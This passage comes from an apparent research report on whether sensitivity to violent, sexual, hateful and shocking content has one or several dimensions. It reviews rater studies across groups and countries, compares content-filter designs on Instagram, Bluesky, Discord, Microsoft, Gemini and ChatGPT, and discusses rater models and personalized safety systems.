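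Ethnic differences depended much more on the category. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 biased images that other raters considered safe, while White raters did not flag 17 that the others did. South Asian raters also flagged several extra violent and explicit images, and Black raters several extra violent ones. Age made little difference to how raters judged violent and explicit images, but the youngest raters flagged more bias.

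A difference in general sensitivity can't easily explain both the gender and the ethnic results. Women flagged roughly as many extra images in one category as in another, and their excess in each of the other categories was at least 9/14 (about 64%) of their excess for bias. If this pattern is typical of a more sensitive group, a group that flagged 24 extra biased images because of its general sensitivity should also have flagged about 15 extra explicit ones. Rastogi and colleagues mention no such excess for Latinx or Black raters. The larger number of biased images can't explain why the gender and ethnic results differ, because men and women rated the same set.

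These groups may not be more sensitive to hateful content in general. Of the 450 biased images, 200 are about ethnicity or nationality and only 50 are about gender. A Latinx rater looking at a stereotype of Mexican men may be reacting to an insult to their own group, and might care less about an insult to someone else's. In that case the image's intercept differs between groups of raters, which is a failure of invariance.

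#### Harm to oneself and to others

Raters also estimated how harmful other people would find each image. All the groups gave higher ratings for other people than for themselves, consistent with the third-person effect.

| Average rating (0 to 4) | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
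| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

The gap between women and men shrank from 0.23 to 0.09, and the gap between Black and White raters from 0.43 to 0.20. One explanation is that raters answering the question about others are all estimating the same thing, so their personal sensitivity affects their answers less. However, the gap between Latinx and White raters rose slightly, from 0.13 to 0.17.

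In an earlier analysis of these ratings, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) suggest that concern for others may also affect judgements of harm. White women often explained their ratings by citing the effect an image might have on other people. But raters had commented on only 8.4% of their ratings, and the researchers used a language model to summarize the comments.

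All these gaps are small compared with the differences within each group. A randomly chosen rating by a woman is higher than one by a man about 55% of the time for harm to self and 52% for harm to others, where 50% would mean no difference. The most cohesive group, Black raters aged 18 to 27, agreed with each other at 0.33 and with everyone else at 0.24. East Asian raters aged 44 and over agreed slightly less with each other (0.19) than with everyone else (0.23). A person's group is therefore a poor guide to their reactions, as it was in the attempts to predict individual ratings from demographic traits.

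DIVE's raters all lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and had volunteered for studies with harmful content, so very sensitive people are probably missing. The paper also doesn't include a factor analysis of individuals. The ratings would allow a rough one, since each person rated about 15 explicit, 12 violent and 22 biased images. Correlating people's averages for the three categories, first within each group and then across groups, would give much more direct evidence about the number of dimensions than any of the gaps between groups.

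### Sex and violence in eight countries

In a survey by Jiang and colleagues that ranked 66 types of harmful post by severity, the correlations between countries' rankings ranged from about 0.63, for Egypt and Vietnam, to 0.89, for India and the Philippines. Every country's top six included at least one type of harm to children or other vulnerable groups, and clickbait ranked last or second to last everywhere.

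There was less agreement about the types in between. The position of adult sexual activity varied by 43 places between countries, and that of images of mutilated people by 39. Countries also disagreed about whether violence or sexual content was worse:

| Median rank (1 is most severe, 66 least) | Violence | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23 | 32 |
| Brazil | 27 | 39.5 |
| Vietnam | 40 | 43.5 |
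| Turkey | 41 | 37.5 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 37.5 |
| India | 43 | 30.5 |
| Egypt | 43 | 21.5 |
| Philippines | 46 | 32 |

Some of these differences are probably noise. About 100 people in each country rated each type of post, and in the United States one step in the ranking is a difference of only about 3% in average severity. The gaps for Vietnam and Turkey are small enough to be due to chance, but the contrast between the United States and Egypt is much larger.

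A single factor could explain even a real reversal. If sexual content has a higher loading than violence, its average rises faster as people become more sensitive, so it could overtake violence in countries where people are more sensitive overall. This survey can't test that explanation. Some people name much larger fines than others, so Jiang and colleagues rescaled each person's answers to run from zero to the same maximum. This made the rankings comparable but removed most of the information about how strict each person was in general.

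Jiang and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the rankings of eight countries, and seven components explained all the variation. Seven dimensions are always enough to describe the differences between eight things, so this result doesn't mean that sensitivity has seven dimensions.

Surveys about free speech also find a shared order across countries, at least in support for restricting different kinds of speech. Pew Research Center's *Global support for principle of free expression* (2015) reports a survey of 40,786 people in 38 countries. Pew's *The boundaries of free speech and a free press* (2015) reports that majorities around the world would allow public criticism of the government, fewer would allow statements that offend minorities or religions, and very few would allow sexually explicit statements or calls for violent protest.

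Americans were more tolerant but ranked the types of content in a similar order. Large majorities would allow offensive statements about minorities, 52% would allow sexually explicit statements and 44% calls for violent protest. Differences between countries in general tolerance for speech could produce this pattern. But *Who Cares About Free Speech?* (2021), a survey of 33 countries, found that people everywhere support free speech in principle, while support for allowing controversial statements varies much more between countries. Countries therefore seem to differ more about particular content than about the general idea.

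### Offensive comments in 21 countries

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found social media comments. Each person rated 35 comments on a five-point scale starting at 0. The average was highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13). It was lowest, at 0.80, in Oceania and in a group of East and Southeast Asian countries that included China. The averages differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, and differences in age, gender or social status didn't explain the regional pattern.

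These differences are small, though, compared with those between individuals. Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. So about 92% of the variance between people was within countries. If the proportions were similar for other kinds of content, combining all 21 countries could create a correlation of at most about 0.08 between two otherwise unrelated sensitivities. National differences are therefore unlikely to explain correlations as high as Zhang's 0.58.

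Participants also completed the MFQ-2, the questionnaire about six moral foundations. Two of the foundations, care and purity, explained part of the difference between regions. A person who scored one point above their country's average on care gave offence ratings 0.14 points higher, and for purity the difference was 0.05 points. A country's average score on either foundation had no clear effect. This is only weak evidence that national values don't matter, because 21 countries were too few to measure their effect precisely, and the estimate for care was larger for countries (0.27) than for individuals.

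In the region that included China, people who valued care and purity more tended to give lower offence ratings, the opposite of the usual pattern. Davani and colleagues think the Chinese sample may explain this, because an unusually large share of its members were between 30 and 50 years old. If the reversal is real, a low offence rating may mean something different in that region.

Language is another reason to doubt that the ratings are fully comparable. All the comments were in English, and all participants said they read it well. Yet people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region that included China. It seems unlikely that Americans and Australians understood the comments less well. Some people elsewhere may have guessed rather than admit confusion.

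*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) measured the spread of the regions' majority verdicts on each comment. The average spread was 0.47 for comments that named a group such as Muslims or transgender people, 0.41 for randomly chosen ambiguous comments and 0.31 for comments with moral language.

These verdicts can differ from what a region's overall strictness would predict. Most raters in Oceania considered a complaint about transgender athletes offensive and most in sub-Saharan Africa didn't, although people in Oceania were less easily offended overall. This single example is weak evidence, because a region's verdict could depend on as few as three people. The averages are more reliable, since about 1,800 of the comments mentioned a social group. Together with DIVE's results for biased images, they suggest that social groups differ most in how they react to content about particular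 groups of people.

### Testing all four kinds of content

These comparisons show that average reactions differ between countries and social groups, but they don't test whether reactions have the same structure in each. A direct test would check measurement invariance on a questionnaire that covers all four kinds of content. None of the research considered so far does this, because the scales described earlier each leave some out, and DIVE has no separate category for shocking imagery.

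Related research is only partly encouraging. Researchers disagree about whether the five moral foundations appear in the same form across about 30 countries, and the dispute is largely about configural invariance, the least demanding level of measurement invariance. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, researchers have extended invariance tests to second-order models, so they could test a model with a general sensitivity above four specific ones. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* tests a health questionnaire across combinations of social groups. A similar analysis of sensitivity would need larger groups than DIVE's, which average about 21 people.

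If the test showed that only the intercepts differed, people everywhere would have the same kinds of sensitivity, but the same answer would indicate different levels of sensitivity in different countries. If the questions worked the same way but the correlations between the factors differed, one overall score could describe people well in some countries and badly in others. If even the configural model failed, the number of dimensions would depend on the country.

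## One slider or several: the design of content controls

Designers of content controls have to choose between one slider and several before researchers have established how many dimensions sensitivity has. One slider is enough if people differ mainly in general sensitivity, while separate sliders make sense if they mind different kinds of content. Many designers probably chose for other reasons, such as wanting a short settings page or already having a classifier with certain categories. But the choice determines how well a product can serve people like Ines and Karl.

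### Controls in use

Instagram's Sensitive Content Control is a single setting with three levels, which *Updates to the Sensitive Content Control* lists as More, Standard and Less. The same level applies to videos of people fighting, pictures of people in see-through clothing, and promotions for vaping products, cosmetic procedures and weight-loss supplements. Someone who wants to see fewer weight-loss supplements has to see fewer fights too. The setting also affects only posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so it couldn't have helped the woman who was avoiding her friends' pregnancy announcements.

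An age tier is also a single level, but the user's age determines it. Meta's *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026) describes a default for under-18s that the company modelled on the criteria for 13+ films, without involving the American film ratings board. Teenagers need a parent's permission to leave it, and parents can choose a stricter tier called Limited Content.

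Film and game ratings usually combine an age tier with short descriptions of the content, such as "strong violence". A parent can use the tier as a rough guide and make exceptions for the kinds of content they mind more or less. The social network Bluesky also combines a general setting with specific ones. AT Protocol's *Labels*, part of the documentation for the system Bluesky runs on, lists separate labels for pornography, milder sexual content, nudity, and violence or gore. Users can hide posts with a given label, put a warning on them or ignore the label. While a general switch for adult content is off, the app hides pornography, milder sexual content and gore, whatever the user has chosen for each. Independent moderation services can add their own labels, such as a warning for spiders.

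Microsoft and Google let developers who build on their AI models set a separate filter level for each category of harmful content. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes four categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm). The software grades content in each category as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and by default blocks medium and high in all four. Developers can set different levels for what users type and what the model writes.

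According to Google's *Safety settings*, developers who use its Gemini models can set separate thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to get round the filters. These adjustable filters are off by default in recent models. No setting covers gore, since "dangerous content" means content that promotes or enables dangerous activities.

The two companies also define their levels differently. Microsoft's filter blocks content by its severity, whereas Google's blocks it by the probability that it is unsafe. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many readers would find the second worse. A person who can tolerate mild violence but not severe violence needs a severity scale, because making a probability filter stricter mainly blocks more doubtful cases.

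In both systems the developer chooses the levels, and the people who use the finished app may never see them. Discord, a chat service, lets adults choose for themselves. It has one filter for sexual images and another for violent or disturbing ones. Users can set each filter to show, blur or block the images it detects, with separate settings for friends, strangers and group channels, making six settings in total. By default, Discord shows sensitive images sent by friends and blocks those sent by strangers, which makes sense if surprise and consent affect how disturbing an image is.

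| Control | Violence | Sexual material | Hate speech | Shocking imagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's sensitive-content setting | Shared level | Shared level | Not listed | Not listed |
| Gemini API | No setting | Own level | Own level | No setting |
| Microsoft's filters | Own level | Own level | Own level | No setting |
| Bluesky's protocol-wide labels | Shared label | Three labels | No label | Shared with violence |
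| Discord | Shared filter | Own filter | No filter | Shared with violence |

None of these controls has separate settings for violence and shocking imagery. Yet wounds and corpses can provoke pathogen disgust, unlike a bloodless fight. On Discord, Ines would have to filter out fights as well as wounds. Combining the two makes classification easier, since many images are both violent and disgusting, but it wouldn't suit people who mind only one of them.

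Keyword filters don't need categories. Microsoft lets developers block lists of words, and *Moderation API*, a guide for developers of Bluesky apps, includes muted words. These filters suit people with personal triggers as long as the trigger appears in the text, but a photograph of a necklace, for example, usually comes with no mention of jewellery. Filters can also miss misspelled words, and Meta is still working to make its blocks on teenagers' searches for words such as "gore" catch misspellings.

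### ChatGPT's teen and adult modes

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that users get automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18. This version tightens the rules on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sexual or graphic content together. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* also mentions viral challenges, romantic roleplay and extreme beauty standards. Parents with linked accounts can change a setting for sensitive content.

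Tightening all content restrictions together makes more sense for teenagers than for adults. OpenAI is trying to protect teenagers from content that may harm them, whether or not they mind seeing it, so low correlations between their sensitivities to different kinds of content don't count against this approach. The teenage tier is still crude, because a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old start with the same protections. OpenAI publishes separate test results for violence, sexual content, self-harm and other categories, so it could in principle adjust the protections for each category separately.

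A stricter tier helps only if the model follows it. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens extensively and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

OpenAI's planned adult mode would have loosened the rules for erotic content while keeping other categories blocked. Chief executive Sam Altman announced it in October 2025. OpenAI delayed it twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't cancelled the plan but still had no launch date. For now, ChatGPT can discuss sex education and relationships but may refuse to write explicit material.

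OpenAI halted "Adult Mode" because it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment first, according to Android Authority. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and that the company's age check mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, about 12 million of 100 million weekly underage users would get access. These reported reasons have little to do with how adults' sensitivities are structured.

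### What a single slider loses

To see how much a single slider loses, suppose that each user has an ideal filter setting for each of k kinds of content. Standardize the settings so that each has a variance of 1, and suppose that every pair correlates at r. The single level closest to all of a user's ideal settings is their average. The sum of the k settings has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, and dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

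variance of the average = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

This is also the share of total variance in ideal settings that the slider captures. The rest comes from differences between a user's own settings, such as Ines wanting a strict filter for gore and a loose one for sex. With four kinds of content, the slider captures 70% of the variance when r is 0.6, the same share as the first eigenvalue in pattern A. When r is 0.3, it captures 47.5%.

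If the ideal settings follow a normal distribution, the formula also shows how often the slider will be badly wrong:

| Four kinds of content, slider at the user's average | r = 0.6 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance captured | 70% | 47.5% |
| Typical gap between the slider and an ideal setting | 0.55 SD | 0.72 SD |
| Settings that are wrong by more than 1 SD | 7% | 17% |
| Users with at least one such setting | about 22% | about 46% |

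(SD is the standard deviation of ideal settings across users.)

If a slider set at a user's average is too strict for some kinds of content, it must be too lax for others by the same total amount. Ines would see wounds she wanted to avoid and miss love scenes she would have enjoyed. A company that counted only complaints about disturbing posts would notice only the first problem.

Many people wouldn't set the slider to their average sensitivity. Someone who dreads one kind of content may set it as strictly as that kind requires, which prevents under-filtering but makes the filter too strict for everything else. This roughly triples average over-filtering for each kind of content, from 0.22 to 0.65 standard deviations at r = 0.6 and from 0.29 to 0.86 at r = 0.3. People who hate to miss anything and set the slider by the kind of content they mind least avoid over-filtering, but see more of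 the other kinds than they want.

These figures are only a rough guide, because the available correlations come from surveys of sensitivity, not from the filter settings people choose. Noise in the survey answers also makes a single slider look worse than it is. If the true correlation is 0.75, as in the earlier example of noisy scores, the slider captures 81% of the variance.

The value of a second slider also depends on the pattern of correlations. In pattern B, where sensitivities form two pairs, adding a second slider raises the variance captured from 45% to 80%. In pattern A, it raises it only from 70% to 80%. So a second slider is well worth adding if the public resembles pattern B, but much less so if it resembles pattern A.

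Even a separate slider for each kind of content would miss reactions to particular things. A more precise violence setting would not have helped the man with an eating disorder who wanted to see his friends but not their meals.

### How people handle the settings

All of this assumes that people can find the setting they want. Jhaver and colleagues tested that assumption with a simulated feed of 30 Twitter comments, ranging from harmless to extremely toxic. Their interviewees tried an on-off switch for toxicity, a word filter and two five-level sliders. The levels on one slider were labeled by how toxic the removed comments were ("very toxic"), and those on the other by how much the filter would remove ("some moderation"). The interviewees also saw pictures of Instagram's setting and of Bleep, Intel's tool for filtering voice chat in games, which has separate sliders for categories such as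 misogyny and aggression.

Some people found the on-off switch too blunt because it left the feed unnaturally positive. Most preferred the finer control of sliders and categories, and two liked being able to set each category separately. But more levels didn't always give people more control. One man saw little difference between the first two levels of a slider or between the last two, and thought three levels would be enough. That may be partly because moving one level in the simulation changed only five comments.

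The labels caused more trouble because people didn't know what "toxicity" covered or how the software would decide that one insult was worse than another. A woman who didn't mind name-calling but wanted to avoid misogyny couldn't tell what would happen to a post that contained both. Commercial categories also overlap. In Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, bullying appears under hate, violence and self-harm, so if a developer loosens one of the three, the other two may still block the same insult.

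Examples helped people understand the levels but also exposed them to the kind of comment they wanted to avoid. Word filters were easy to understand but hard to use well, because people had to think of every offensive word and its misspellings. One woman was uncomfortable typing a racial slur into the filter. The same word can also be an insult in one group and a friendly greeting in another, so a filter that hides a slur everywhere may hide conversations among the people it is meant to protect.

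Several interviewees were willing to do this work because they thought their preferences were unusual, but others were unwilling. A software engineer imagined coming home tired and refusing to click through so many options. A physical therapist used social media to relax at lunch and didn't want to feel that she was "designing or customizing or engineering". Jhaver and colleagues conclude that many people will keep the default, so platforms need to choose it carefully.

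The way a company describes a slider also matters. Bleep outraged many people because its sliders let users ask for "some" or "most" of the aggression. Similar sliders on the streaming site Twitch caused no such reaction, perhaps because users chose how much aggression to filter out.

These interviews are good evidence about what confuses people, but not about how common each problem is. Jhaver and colleagues chose people who had encountered toxic content and gave thoughtful answers to a recruitment question, so the participants probably cared more about filters than most users do. The sliders also covered only toxic text, so the interviews can't show whether people would want separate controls for gore and sex.

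### A main slider with optional overrides

The best argument for a single slider is that people will use it. It takes a few seconds to set, needs only one label and still captures most of the variance if sensitivities correlate at about 0.6. People are more likely to leave every setting at its default when there are more of them, and precise controls don't help someone who never opens the settings page. Even EFF, a digital rights group that helps readers customize Bluesky, calls the range of choices there "both powerful and overwhelming".

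The case for several settings is strongest for people whose needs differ sharply between categories. Müller (2025) complained on a Microsoft support forum that the self-harm filter was blocking transcripts of psychiatric sessions that clinicians had to document. Such a clinic needs to loosen only that filter, but with a single slider it would also have to loosen the filters for sex, violence and hate, for no benefit.

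One of Jhaver and colleagues' interviewees, a student in Australia, suggested a compromise. He found setting each category tedious and wanted one main slider, with topic filters that people could search for and add if they needed them. In its simplest form, this design gives every kind of content the level of the main slider unless the user overrides it:

setting for kind k = main level + override for kind k

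All the overrides start at zero. The formula resembles the view that people have a general sensitivity as well as specific ones, but the design would be useful even if the general factor were only a statistical summary.

A main slider with one override can capture most of the variance in users' ideal settings. Suppose each user separately sets the kind of content that fits the main slider worst, then moves the main slider to the average of their ideal settings for the other three. Under the same assumptions as before, this captures about 93% of the variance at r = 0.6 and 87% at r = 0.3. If the designer instead chose one kind for everyone to set separately, the figures would be about 80% and 65%.

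| Four kinds of content | r = 0.6 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One slider | 70% | 47.5% |
| One slider and a second that the designer chose | 80% | 65% |
| One slider and one override that the user chose | 93% | 87% |
| Four sliders | 100% | 100% |

The advantage comes from letting people choose different overrides. Ines would use hers for gore and Karl his for sex, while people with similar settings for every category wouldn't need one. The calculation assumes that users know where the single slider suits them worst and set that category perfectly, so the real gain would be smaller. But most of the gain should remain if people are somewhat imprecise, and those who don't set an override are no worse off than with a single slider.

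Designers would still have to decide what happens to Ines's gore setting when she makes the main slider stricter. It could move with the slider, which suits someone who always minds gore a bit more than other content, or stay where she put it, which suits someone with an absolute limit. Designers would also need a rule for posts that belong to two categories. Applying the stricter setting is safer, but Karl may then miss a surgery film that includes nudity.

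Another interviewee pointed out that people may not know what bothers them until they see it. Jhaver and colleagues therefore recommend offering controls at that moment, for example when someone reports a post. The app could ask whether to hide similar posts and save the answer as an override. It could also infer thresholds from what people skip or watch, though morbid curiosity makes viewing a poor guide to tolerance. In a chatbot, changing one setting may also change the model's behaviour in other categories.

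The default can be stricter for some kinds of content than for others. Even if people's sensitivities to different kinds of content were perfectly correlated, the public might on average want stricter limits on gore than on nudity. The main slider could start each kind at its own level and then adjust all the levels together.

### Limits that don't depend on taste

A personal setting is appropriate when the harm from seeing something falls mainly on the person who chooses to see it. A viewer's tolerance does not protect the child in a recording of sexual abuse, or the people someone might attack after reading instructions for a weapon. Mill's harm principle allows limits in both cases.

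Some companies already exclude certain content from adjustable controls. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons that developers can't turn off. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* adds a fixed filter for personal information, which can expose people who never agreed to share it. Bluesky's *Composable Moderation* describes a plan to remove illegal content first and apply users' settings only to what remained. Bluesky's protocol also has a label that hides a post, and users can't override it.

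A single category often includes both content that is a matter of taste and content that is dangerous. Microsoft's definition of sexual content covers both erotic language and child exploitation, so a developer's tolerance for the first should never decide how the second is handled. Google lets developers allow more "dangerous" content in video game dialogue, but its protection against dangerous weapons stays on. A fixed limit therefore needs its own narrow definition. The strictest setting of an ordinary slider would block too much for most people, and anyone who moved the slider would lose the protection.

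But some fixed limits do not protect third parties. Instagram removes adult nudity for everyone, and its sensitivity setting affects only milder material. A company may have commercial reasons for such a rule or worry about younger users, but Mill's principle gives little support for banning consensual nudity between adults. Microsoft requires customers to get approval before turning off any of the four main filters. This policy treats sexual content and violence as equally hazardous, though the justification for restricting each may be very different.

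Hate speech is harder to classify. A personal filter can keep it from upsetting a reader, but a post that encourages attacks on a minority can endanger people who have hidden it from their own feeds. Incitement therefore belongs with the fixed limits, while a crude joke about nationalities might be left to users. Laws also differ on where incitement begins, so a global platform can't use one legal definition everywhere.

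Content about suicide or eating disorders raises another problem, because the person at risk is often the one who wants to see it. Someone's high tolerance for such material doesn't show that it is safe for them. Mill would usually leave such decisions to adults, but he excluded children from his principle, which fits OpenAI's decision to restrict these topics for teenagers. For adults, a cautious default with exceptions for people such as Müller's clinicians seems reasonable, but it rests on paternalism as well as on preventing harm to others.

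The people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed wanted some fixed limits too. They agreed that platforms should remove the worst content, such as calls to violence, for everyone. They also thought that some things, such as news of missing children, should get through every filter. One interviewee, a comedian in India who had received rape threats, didn't want a filter to hide those threats from her, because they might be her only warning of an attack.

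## How rater models and preference models represent sensitivity

A company can estimate people's limits from the ratings they give or the choices they make, instead of asking them to describe those limits on a settings page. Designers still have to decide how many numbers describe each person, and they usually do so when they write the model's equation.

### One number per rater

Hate speech research offers a clear early example. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 American crowdworkers label 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each person read 26 comments and answered ten questions about each one, such as how insulting or dehumanizing it was. The researchers then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical method for ratings by people who differ in strictness:

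log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Pₖ is the chance that rater j gives comment n the label k on question i, and Pₖ₋₁ is the chance of the next label down. The log of their ratio (the log-odds) depends on four things:

- θₙ, the comment's hate score
- δᵢ, the difficulty of the question (few comments get a high label for supporting genocide, so that question is difficult)
- αⱼ, the rater's severity
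- τₖ, the difficulty of the step from one label to the next

The word "severity" fits exams, where a severe examiner gives low marks. Here a higher label means more hateful, so a rater with a high αⱼ is tolerant, and the most sensitive raters have negative values. If the other three terms add up to 1, a rater with an αⱼ of 0 who is choosing between two neighbouring labels picks the higher one 73% of the time. A sensitive rater with an αⱼ of −1 picks it 88% of the time, and a tolerant rater with an αⱼ of 1 picks it 50% of the time.

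Each rater has a single αⱼ, which shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every comment and every question. If one rater is stricter than another about insults, the equation implies that they are also stricter about threats by the same amount. This is the most restrictive form of the one-factor model, in which all loadings are equal.

The model has an advantage over a majority vote because it doesn't count all disagreement as error. Kennedy and colleagues point out that a strict rater and a lenient one should give the same comment different labels, and that what matters is that each is consistent. They estimated rater severity with a reliability of 94%.

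That figure, like a high Cronbach's alpha, doesn't show that raters differ in only one way. It may also be too high, because the model treats a person's ten answers about a comment as independent evidence, while someone who finds a comment vile will probably rate it high on most of the questions. The researchers also used measures of fit, among other checks, to remove raters who seemed careless. A careful rater who minds slurs against one group much more than slurs against another would also fit a one-number model badly, and could have been removed too.

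### One number per kind of content

Now extend the model to an imaginary survey that covers both hate speech and gore, with one yes-or-no question about whether to hide each post. Rater A is strict on hate (an α of −1.5) and lenient on gore (1.5), while Rater B is the reverse. Both average zero. For a borderline post, where the other terms cancel out, these are the chances that each rater would hide it:

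| | Hateful post | Gory photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A, one α per kind | 82% | 18% |
| Rater B, one α per kind | 18% | 82% |
| Either rater, a single α | 50% | 50% |

With a single severity number, the two raters are identical, and a filter based on that number would do no better than chance for either of them. More ratings wouldn't help, because they would only confirm that both averages are zero. Replacing αⱼ with a separate number for each kind of content solves the problem and turns the equation into a version of the correlated-factors model.

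Measuring a person's sensitivity to each kind of content separately requires more ratings. Kennedy and colleagues paid each person $7 for a task that typically took 49 minutes. To collect 26 ratings of each of the four kinds of content at that rate, they would have needed more than three hours of each person's time and paid each person $28.

Partial pooling lowers the cost. It splits each person's severity into an overall level and a deviation for each kind of content:

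αⱼ,c = αⱼ + dⱼ,c

Here c is the kind of content. The estimate of each deviation dⱼ,c starts at zero and moves away from it only as far as the person's ratings justify. This is the same structure as the main slider with overrides, except that the model estimates the overrides from the ratings.

The invented survey of 80 pictures, used earlier to split up the variance in ratings, shows how much this helps. In it, sensitivities to any two kinds of content correlated at 0.67, and single ratings were very noisy. People differ in their sensitivity to each kind of content, and the table gives the share of those differences that each of three methods would capture. All three methods pull uncertain estimates towards the population average. Each person rates the same number of pictures of each of the four kinds.

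| Ratings per person | One severity | Four separate severities | Four with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 20% | 34% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% | 63% |
| 64 | 69% | 80% | 84% |

When people give few ratings, a model with one severity per person does better than a model with four separate severities, even though people in this survey do have four. The one-severity model never exceeds 75%, however many ratings people give. Partial pooling does best at every number of ratings, and it reaches 80% with 48 ratings, while separate severities need 64.

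Pooling uses the general factor to estimate a person's sensitivity to one kind of content from their ratings of another. If someone has rated only 16 gory pictures and is more sensitive to them than average, the best guess is that they are also more sensitive than average to hate speech, by a little over half as much. This is better than no guess for most people, but it is wrong for Rater B. It takes many ratings to identify people like B, whose sensitivity differs sharply between kinds of content. After four ratings of each kind, the model's estimate includes only a quarter of any gap between a person's ratings of gore and their own overall average, and after 16 it includes 57%.

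### One severity, many scales

People also use rating scales differently. One rater may give only the lowest and highest scores while another stays near the middle, and a single shift up or down can't describe that difference. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes much weaker assumptions than a Rasch model does. It assumes that each piece of content has one true severity, V, which nobody can observe directly. Raters can differ both in how they perceive V and in how they turn that perception into scores, as long as more severe content tends to get higher scores.

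To assess how well a rater's scores track severity, they then measure whether each step up the rater's scale goes with a higher chance that the content is unsafe, and whether the rater separates unsafe from safe content at all. Since V can't be observed, they must use the verdicts of trained experts or of the other raters as a proxy.

Even with this flexibility, no single V can be the main influence on both Rater A and Rater B if A finds the hateful post worse than the gory photograph and B finds the photograph worse. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that V could have several dimensions, and say that their measures would then apply to each dimension separately, provided raters also score each one separately.

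Mishra and colleagues' analysis of DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images rated by 30 demographic groups, suggests that sensitivity to harmful content has more than one dimension. When the other raters supplied the standard for severity, groups of Black raters tracked it worst on both measures. When experts supplied the standard, this was no longer true, and higher scores were least informative about severity in the Latinx and East Asian groups. If everyone ranked severity in the same order, changing the standard should affect all the groups in much the same way. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two standards also differ in how noisy they are and in the threshold they set for harm. Mishra and colleagues think the crowd's average may miss harms that Black raters see and the experts' guidelines cover.

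The second dataset contained 107,620 comments rated for toxicity by Americans. Higher toxicity scores from people who considered religion important were a weaker sign that others would find the comment toxic. A developer who interpreted a low result as carelessness would remove the people whose sensitivities differ from the majority's. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups, and recommend examining the items raters disagree on.

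### Systems that adapt to the user

Three recent systems go further and change what each person sees. They represent a user in very different ways.

#### Image generation

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lists seven categories on which people may reasonably differ: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking content and propaganda. Each user either allows or bans each category. The list covers all four kinds of content this report follows, and it separates violence from shocking imagery, which few commercial controls do. The system combines these choices with the user's age, gender, religion and health in an embedding (a long list of numbers), which an added component feeds into the image generator.

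For training, the researchers made pairs of images, one harmful and one safe. When the prompt is harmful, the safe image counts as preferred if the user bans that category of harm, and the harmful image counts as preferred if the user allows it. An image passes the test if it stays within the user's limits. With the image generator SDXL, 68% of images passed for users included in the training and 65% for new users. With the best alternative, in which a language model rewrote each prompt to suit the user, 57% and 54% passed.

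All 1,000 users were simulated. The researchers picked combinations of attributes and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, infer what such a person would want to avoid. The same model also judged whether the images passed, although its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts. The weakness of this design shows in a comparison of partial versions, which the researchers ran on an older image generator:

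| Information about the user | Images that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Personal attributes only | 38% |
| Allowed and banned categories only | 51% |
| Both | 64% |

The category lists help more than the personal attributes. The attributes still add 13 points, but they were almost certain to help because a language model had derived the preferences from them. Among real raters, age, gender, race and education barely improved predictions for new people. Lei and colleagues recommend that real systems let users state their limits instead of inferring them from demographics.

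#### Film and game recommendations

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, trained chatbots to recommend films and games without suggesting any that would distress the person asking. A user has one or more of 20 sensitivity traits for films, such as an aversion to gore, or of 10 for games. Each film has a score from 0 to 3 on five dimensions taken from IMDb's guide for parents: sex and nudity, violence and gore, profanity, drugs and alcohol, and frightening scenes. Each trait gives these dimensions different weights, and the film's risk for a person with that trait is

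risk = (sum of weight × score) / (3 × sum of weights)

Suppose an aversion to gore has a weight of 0.8 for violence and 0.2 for frightening scenes (invented numbers). A film that scores 3 for violence and 1 for frightening scenes then has a risk of 2.6/3, or 0.87. That is above the cut-off of 0.66, so the chatbot shouldn't recommend it. Sex scenes have no weight for this trait.

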